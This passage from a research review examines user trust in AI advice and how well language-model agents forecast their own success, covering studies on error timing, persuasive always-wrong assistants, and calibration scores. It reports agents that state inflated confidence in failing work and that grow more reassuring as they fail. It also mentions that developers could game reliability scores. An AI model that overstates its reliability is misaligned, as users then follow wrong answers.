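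The effect of a single error on trust can also depend on when it happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people took the role of either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media, and assessed an AI that classified 14 images. The AI either made no errors or raised one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image.

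Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Averaged over severe and mild errors, trust was 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one, so timing alone made little difference. When Freel and colleagues left out the participants who saw no error, timing no longer mattered significantly more for severe errors than for mild ones (p = .08).

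Every AI that made an error had the same accuracy, 13 out of 14. If accuracy is constant, trusting an AI less because its error came late is a mistake. It makes sense if accuracy can change, because a late error may be the start of a decline, while 13 right answers after an early error suggest that the problem has passed. One participant who saw the error first described the AI as going from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect of an error's timing by arranging a system's outputs to end on a success.

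### Assistants that are always wrong

The clearest evidence on feedback comes from four experiments with conversational assistants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. Each participant's adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

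The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Told the true answers? | Assistant had always been right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
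| 3: participant confident and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When participants learned the true answer after each conversation, they relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong than on one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. The third experiment is the stronger test because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

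Everyone in the first two experiments had read a warning that "The advisor may not always be correct" and had been asked to think critically about what it said. Even so, 89% of the participants in the second experiment were ready to accept an answer from an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. The warning may still have had some effect, which the experiments couldn't measure because they had no unwarned group.

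Participants noticed some of the errors without feedback. When they disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations of the second experiment, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also more often rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken. But in the fifth conversation, about a question they were unsure of, participants who had used the always-wrong assistant followed it as readily as the others did. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel confident enough to keep their own answer without concluding that the assistant is unreliable.

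Even with feedback, people mostly adjusted how much they relied on the assistant overall. On the final question in the first experiment, they adopted its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, which was not a significant difference. They showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong on questions they were unsure about. Across all four experiments combined, the assistants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but mainly with people who were already confident in their own answers.

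The third experiment also shows how a reliable agent can mislead users when it suddenly fails. Participants had answered the final question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, but the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had seen feedback confirm four correct answers from the assistant, 67% gave up their own correct one. They had good reason to trust the assistant's record, but they could not tell from it that the next answer would be wrong.

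Reliance on the assistants also started high. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the model persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation. It persuaded 90% after four correct answers, a difference that was not significant, and 55% after a mixed record. New users can therefore rely heavily on an assistant without first seeing a long run of successes.

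These were extreme conditions. The assistants were trying to persuade people, participants earned nothing extra for being right, and each person had only five short conversations. An assistant that makes honest mistakes might be less convincing, and people with more at stake might check its claims.

### Showing people a model's limitations

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested whether detailed information about a model's weaknesses helps people as they gain experience with it. 418 adults in the UK each rated 15 predictions from a skin-cancer classifier. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the photograph that most influenced it. Beforehand, one group saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. The other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions,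 both or neither.

Learning about this weakness, compared with seeing no examples, affected ratings of individual predictions but had no reliable effect on overall trust in the system. Its effect on calibration depended on which of six measures of the classifier's performance was used. The two groups differed significantly in how well their trust matched three of the measures, and in how well their estimates of the classifier's accuracy matched four. The experiment did not measure whether participants would have acted on the predictions.

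Participants showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is only weak evidence that they can't learn, because they never found out which predictions were correct, and the researchers could not get reliable estimates from their model of calibration over time. The cases also came in random order, so the classifier did not get steadily better or worse.

The paper concludes that the cases people saw mattered more than the information they had read, but its way of measuring calibration exaggerates the difference. It measures calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the classifier's accuracy on the set of cases that person saw. If everyone rated every prediction at 70 out of 100, people whose classifier was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated and people whose classifier was 90% accurate would not. The trust ratings themselves don't have this problem.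 The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in those ratings, and the information explained another 5.4%.

### When a warning could add the most

None of these experiments compared people who knew that a decline was coming with people who did not. Peters and Scharlau varied a general warning during a real decline, but did not tell participants when the advice would get worse. The earlier experiments with pilots and pothole inspectors paired a changing display with changes in accuracy, but did not test how the display's value depends on feedback. The rest of this section is therefore inference.

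A warning should help users most when they get little feedback. Suppose the lawyer's agent falls from 95% accuracy on typed contracts to 60% on scans, and the lawyer checks a random tenth of its dates. The date from each scan has a 4% chance of being both wrong and checked (0.4 × 0.1), so the lawyer finds the first error at the 25th scan on average. By then the agent has made about ten errors, and the lawyer has missed nine of them. If the lawyer learned the true date after every scan, they would find the first error after 2.5 scans on average.

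One error may not change the lawyer's mind, either. A wrong date is eight times as likely at 60% accuracy as at 95%. If the lawyer had thought there was a 5% chance that the agent had got worse, finding one error should raise this to about 30%. A specific warning before the first scan could prompt the lawyer to check every date from the beginning.

Late feedback can be as unhelpful as none. The lawyer may discover a wrong expiry date only when a lease lapses, months after the agent finished the whole batch. Jones and colleagues add that outcomes often have several causes, so a user may not know whether to blame the agent. People's trust also changes without feedback. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Lu and Yin found that people with limited feedback on performance use rules of thumb that can produce both overreliance and underreliance.

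A warning could also help when accuracy declines suddenly, because the agent's good record encourages people to follow it and most of the damage may come before they adjust. When the decline is gradual, people have more time to react, but the trust ratings in Peters and Scharlau's experiment suggest that they may not notice the early stages.

However, warnings are most useful when users get no feedback on the agent's accuracy, which is also when users find them hardest to judge. False alarms and accurate warnings would then both have less effect on the agent's credibility. But if the lawyer responds to a warning by checking every scan, those checks will show whether it was justified.

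An agent could also announce when a difficult stretch is over. If trust stays low after accuracy recovers, a message that the remaining contracts are typed might stop the lawyer from checking them all by hand. But in Peters and Scharlau's experiment, people who got no such message used the advice about as well after the bad phase as before it. Such a message might therefore raise users' trust ratings more than it improves their decisions.

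## Tests of whether AI agents can forecast their own accuracy

A warning can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the agent has some way to predict its errors. The navigation robot described earlier predicted its errors by rehearsing its task in simulation. Researchers usually ask agents built on language models for a probability of success, then compare it with what happens.

### How to score a forecast

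An agent's forecasts need to be right on average and higher for tasks where it succeeds than for tasks where it fails. An agent can meet either requirement without the other, so researchers use several scores. Below, c is the agent's stated confidence on a task, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

- Expected calibration error measures whether the averages are right. Researchers group forecasts of similar confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and find the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group. The error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group, and 0 is perfect.
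- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. This is the score that Steyvers and colleagues used for chatbots: how often a success has a higher forecast than a failure, with ties counting as half, so that guessing scores 0.5.
- The Brier score is the average of (c − y)². It depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

An agent gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating its real chance of success. If that chance is p and the agent forecasts c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. An agent with a 40% chance of reading a scan correctly can expect a score of 0.24 if it forecasts 40%, but 0.49 if it forecasts 90%.

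The 100-task example from the beginning shows why one score is not enough. The agent is right on 95% of the 80 easy tasks and 40% of the 20 hard ones, for a total of 84. The user alone is right on 70% of each kind. Suppose the user follows the agent whenever its forecast is above 70%.

| Agent's forecasts | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% on every task | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 84 |
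| 95% on easy tasks, 40% on hard ones | 0 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 90 |
| 99% on easy tasks, 90% on hard ones | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 84 |

The first agent's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they are the same for every task, so they can't help a user decide when to rely on it. Hathidara (2026) warns in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that a constant forecast can make an agent's calibration look excellent. The third agent is overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but its forecasts are more informative. A user who learned that "90%" from this agent means 40% could take over the hard tasks and get 90 right. Correcting the first agent's forecasts in the same way would not help the user choose which tasks to take over.

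### Forecasts before and during coding work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python coding tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt and, separately, attempted the task. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though they were all told that a failure would have serious consequences. Most models were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at predicting which tasks they could solve, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

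In a second experiment, the models used their forecasts to make decisions. Each model received nine coding contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Half of the contracts were for tasks that the model could solve, so the expected profit per contract was:

0.5 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

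A model that accepts every contract makes nothing on average, and so does one that accepts a random half. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones makes 20 cents per contract, and a perfect forecaster makes 50 cents.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or decisions as its failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose. But its AUROC, which measures how well its forecasts separated solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, did not improve. It could already tell them apart to some extent, but it profited from this ability only once it declined more contracts. No model's average forecast fell as low as 50%, the actual share of solvable tasks.

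The test conditions probably helped the models. Their instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The contracts also came from tasks that either all the original models had solved or all had failed, and these may be easier to tell apart than the tasks in an ordinary mixture.

Barkan and colleagues also found that, for each model, a threshold of stated confidence predicted most decisions to accept or decline. They take this as support for treating a model's stated confidence as genuine. However, this evidence is weakened by the fact that the models wrote the percentage and the decision one after the other in the same reply, and may have made the second fit the first.

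The third experiment used 499 tasks in which an agent had to fix a reported problem in existing software. Ten OpenAI and Claude models were each allowed up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command, and after every call they forecast whether they would eventually succeed. Most models' forecasts did not improve as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to as the agents became familiar with the task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and only four models were significantly better at distinguishing the tasks they solved from those they failed after finishing than after their first tool call.

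The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved discrimination, or how well their confidence separated successes from failures. It then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, until discrimination was worse than at the start. A user reading such an agent's progress reports would become more reassured about failing work the longer it went on.

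Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. The third experiment included models that reasoned, but their forecasts were no better than the other models' forecasts.

### Forecasts before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared forecasts made at different stages of 100 harder programming tasks. The forecasts came from a second agent built on the same model as the one doing the work. Before the work began, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed fix. In another version of the review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

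The table shows the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success rate | Before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models were far too confident at each of these stages. The forecasts Gemini made before starting work were so close to 100% that they barely differed from task to task.

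For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made after an ordinary review, although the reviewing agent had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it expected a technical name to be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy fix, it gave 82%, and the fix failed. But none of the differences was statistically significant. If the two stages were equally good and the models' results were independent, the earlier forecasts would do better for all three models one time in eight by chance.

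Forecasts with an AUROC of 0.62 don't help users much. If the forecasts follow normal curves, that AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4, which is roughly how well people separated right from wrong advice in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. If GPT-5.2-Codex warned users about roughly the half of its tasks that it rated least likely to succeed, about 28% of the fixes with a warning would work, compared with 43% of those without one, so users would have to check both groups.

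Forecasts made during the work fell on successful and failing attempts alike. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Claude's fell more on successes (46 percentage points) than on failures (38), so the drop may not reflect a growing awareness of difficulty. Claude's average forecast passed through its true success rate as it fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well forecasts separate successes from failures, dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

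Searching for bugs made the agents' forecasts less overconfident. This could be because they found real problems or because they became less confident in all their fixes. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on fixes that worked and 12 on fixes that failed, which suggests a general loss of confidence. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these two agents found some real problems, though neither difference was significant.

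Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT's average forecast without any search. They used a standard method that uses known results to convert stated confidence into probabilities. For forecasts made after an ordinary review, this cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling forecasts does not change their order, so GPT's AUROC would stay at 0.58. The corrected forecasts are presumably all fairly close to 35%, much like the constant forecast in the first row of the 100-task example.

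Asking several models for a forecast is not a reliable check. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can discriminate well between its successes and failures because it recognises hard tasks or because it recognises when an attempt is going wrong. Suppose the lawyer's agent reads a faded scan six times and gets the date right twice. If it can tell that the scan is hard to read, it can advise the lawyer to read the scan instead. Telling which two readings are right is a different skill, because the scan is equally hard each time.

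Hathidara separated these skills by having an agent attempt the same tasks several times. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and at every step it stated its confidence that it would eventually succeed. In training, it received a reward based mainly on 1 − (c − y)², where c was the stated confidence and y was the outcome of the whole attempt. Hathidara tested four versions of this reward in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which the agent succeeded about 20% of the time.

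Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from lower forecasts across the board. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. (That share is lower than 20% because failed attempts went on for longer.)

The agent's confidence also became better at separating attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. AUROC measured over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. At the first step, before the agent had received any feedback from the game, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Results from later steps are less informative because an attempt that is still running is more likely to fail. Over whole attempts, the number of steps taken predicted failure at least as well as the trained agent's confidence did.

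The improvement came from ranking tasks by difficulty. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward, with no significant gain. In TextWorld, another text game, training helped the agent recognise failing attempts during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

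An agent can give many warnings just by recognising which tasks are hard, as in the 100-task example. But to flag the four easy tasks it gets wrong in that example, it would have to recognise when its own attempts have failed. It could then also discard a bad result and try again without involving the user.

### Skill at a type of task

The lawyer's agent could make a broader forecast from a description of the task, before seeing any scans. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested such forecasts on 31 datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a patient had diabetes and whether a flight would be late. Four models read a description of each task and rated how well they would do, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5.

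GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its results, while those of GPT-4o mini and two small open models were almost unrelated to theirs. How much a model's predictions varied across patients or flights was a better guide to its performance. This accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance between tasks for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that gives every patient nearly the same risk has probably found little useful information in the data, and an observer can notice this without knowing any of the right answers.

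Ren and colleagues also found that "type of task" can be too broad a category. GPT-4o mini's performance varied widely when it predicted different facts from the same dataset. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation, and differences between tasks on the same data accounted for the rest. An agent that finds expiry dates well may therefore do badly on liability clauses in the same contracts.

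### Newer models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Their ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks, but not on a set of general assistant tasks that involved web browsing and handling files, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

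Even this modest progress may not carry over to other kinds of judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a task about the age of an author. It reported that for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a high confidence figure mostly reflected which model had produced it.

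*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, so their confidence varied less than their accuracy. With forecasts like these, the lawyer would trust the agent too little on typed contracts and too much on scans. Task difficulty may also explain part of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, since the agents they tested failed at least 65% of the time.

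Recent models underestimated their general ability in quick experiments published in December 2026. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked models to estimate their score on an index of overall capability, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave about the same estimate as Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from a smaller tier. Recent models barely revised their estimates even when they could search the web and run code to test themselves. Variengien suggests that models' estimates may reflect descriptions of earlier models in their training data more than their own record. A model that relies on such descriptions could give outdated warnings, for example that it is bad at arithmetic.

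### Foreseeing a decline

Studies have measured agents' confidence and declines in their accuracy separately, but none seems to have directly tested whether an agent can predict such a decline. Researchers could test this by asking an agent at the start of a long job how accurate it will be on the first and last parts, then comparing the predicted decline with the real one.

Models get worse over long conversations. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) used 40 scenarios to measure how well models kept to what a dialogue had established. Between turns 20 and 50, the retention rate fell from 92.5% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 47.5% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's rate fell less, from 100% to 95%.

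A model's own mistakes can contribute to a decline in its accuracy over a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that accuracy on each turn fell as the text grew longer, and fell further if the earlier turns contained more errors. Larger models were still vulnerable to their earlier errors, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 however many errors the history contained. An agent could use this pattern to forecast a decline after a known error, but not after an error that nobody had noticed.

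Stated confidence does not reliably follow such changes. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models either useful hints or uninformative ones. Some measures of confidence, especially asking the model for a number, could rise simply because the conversation had continued. Disagreement from a user can also distort confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which persuasion made calibration worse, and a model's probability for its answer could rise as it switched from a right answer to a wrong one. These results come from different models and tasks, but they suggest that an agent could become less accurate and more confident in the same conversation. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) describes calibration during conversations as underexplored.

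Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) provide the closest evidence on unfamiliar material in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*. They trained ten models to predict, before answering multiple-choice questions, whether their answers would be correct. The forecasts tracked the models' accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects they tracked how consistently a model would give the same answer to a question.

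Checking whether a model's answers are consistent can reveal when it is guessing, since its guesses will vary, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the lawyer's agent always misreads one clerk's handwritten 7 as a 1, it will be consistent and therefore confident. Yax and colleagues conclude that calibration training may not teach models to detect confident errors in general. If the lawyer switches from typed contracts to handwritten ones, the agent could make many such errors and might give no warning of them.

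### The agent's statement or a measured record

Somebody could instead test the agent and show users the results. Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring an agent's reliability much as engineers measure that of aircraft and nuclear plants. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability (which includes the calibration and discrimination scores above) and the harm that errors cause.

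Running an agent several times on each task shows whether it keeps failing on the same tasks, which a single accuracy figure does not. Suppose two agents are each right 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, while the other has a 90% chance of success on every task. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. With enough runs, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. A user can learn which tasks the first agent fails and take them over, but can't do this with the second, which is equally likely to fail on any task. The models that the researchers tested had low consistency and often failed tasks that they had solved on another run.

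A record of an agent's measured accuracy can give users a specific warning even if the agent can't judge its own accuracy. Suppose a law firm tests its agent on 50 scans and it gets the date right on 20. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on scans runs from about 26% to 54%. This is well below the 70% that the user in the 100-task example manages alone, so the user should take over the scans. A user who relied on the agent's statement that it is "90% confident" would have left the scans to the agent.

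However, the measured record gives the same figure for every scan, so it cannot show which dates are wrong. To identify those, the user needs a forecast for each answer, and an agent with an AUROC near 0.6 provides only a weak one. The firm can combine the record with the forecasts by tracking how often the agent is right at each level of stated confidence. If the agent is right 40% of the time when it says 90%, the user can read its 90% as 40%. This corrects the average forecast and keeps whatever ability the forecasts have to separate right answers from wrong ones. The firm should keep separate records for typed contracts and scans, because the findings of Michael and colleagues suggest that a forecast of 90% could correspond to different accuracy on easy and hard work.

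Measurements go out of date when a company changes the model or the documents change, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating them. Wrong answer keys can also make an agent look overconfident when it was right. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test, and calibration looked much better after Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks. Sheidlower and colleagues' experiment with household robots showed that users can still make poor decisions when the figures are accurate.

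Results from somebody else's tests may also be a poor guide to how the agent will handle the lawyer's documents, since performance can vary widely between tasks that look alike. A vendor has a reason to choose favourable tests, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. The firm can avoid both problems by testing the agent on its own scans. At ten minutes each, checking 50 of them would take a little over eight hours.
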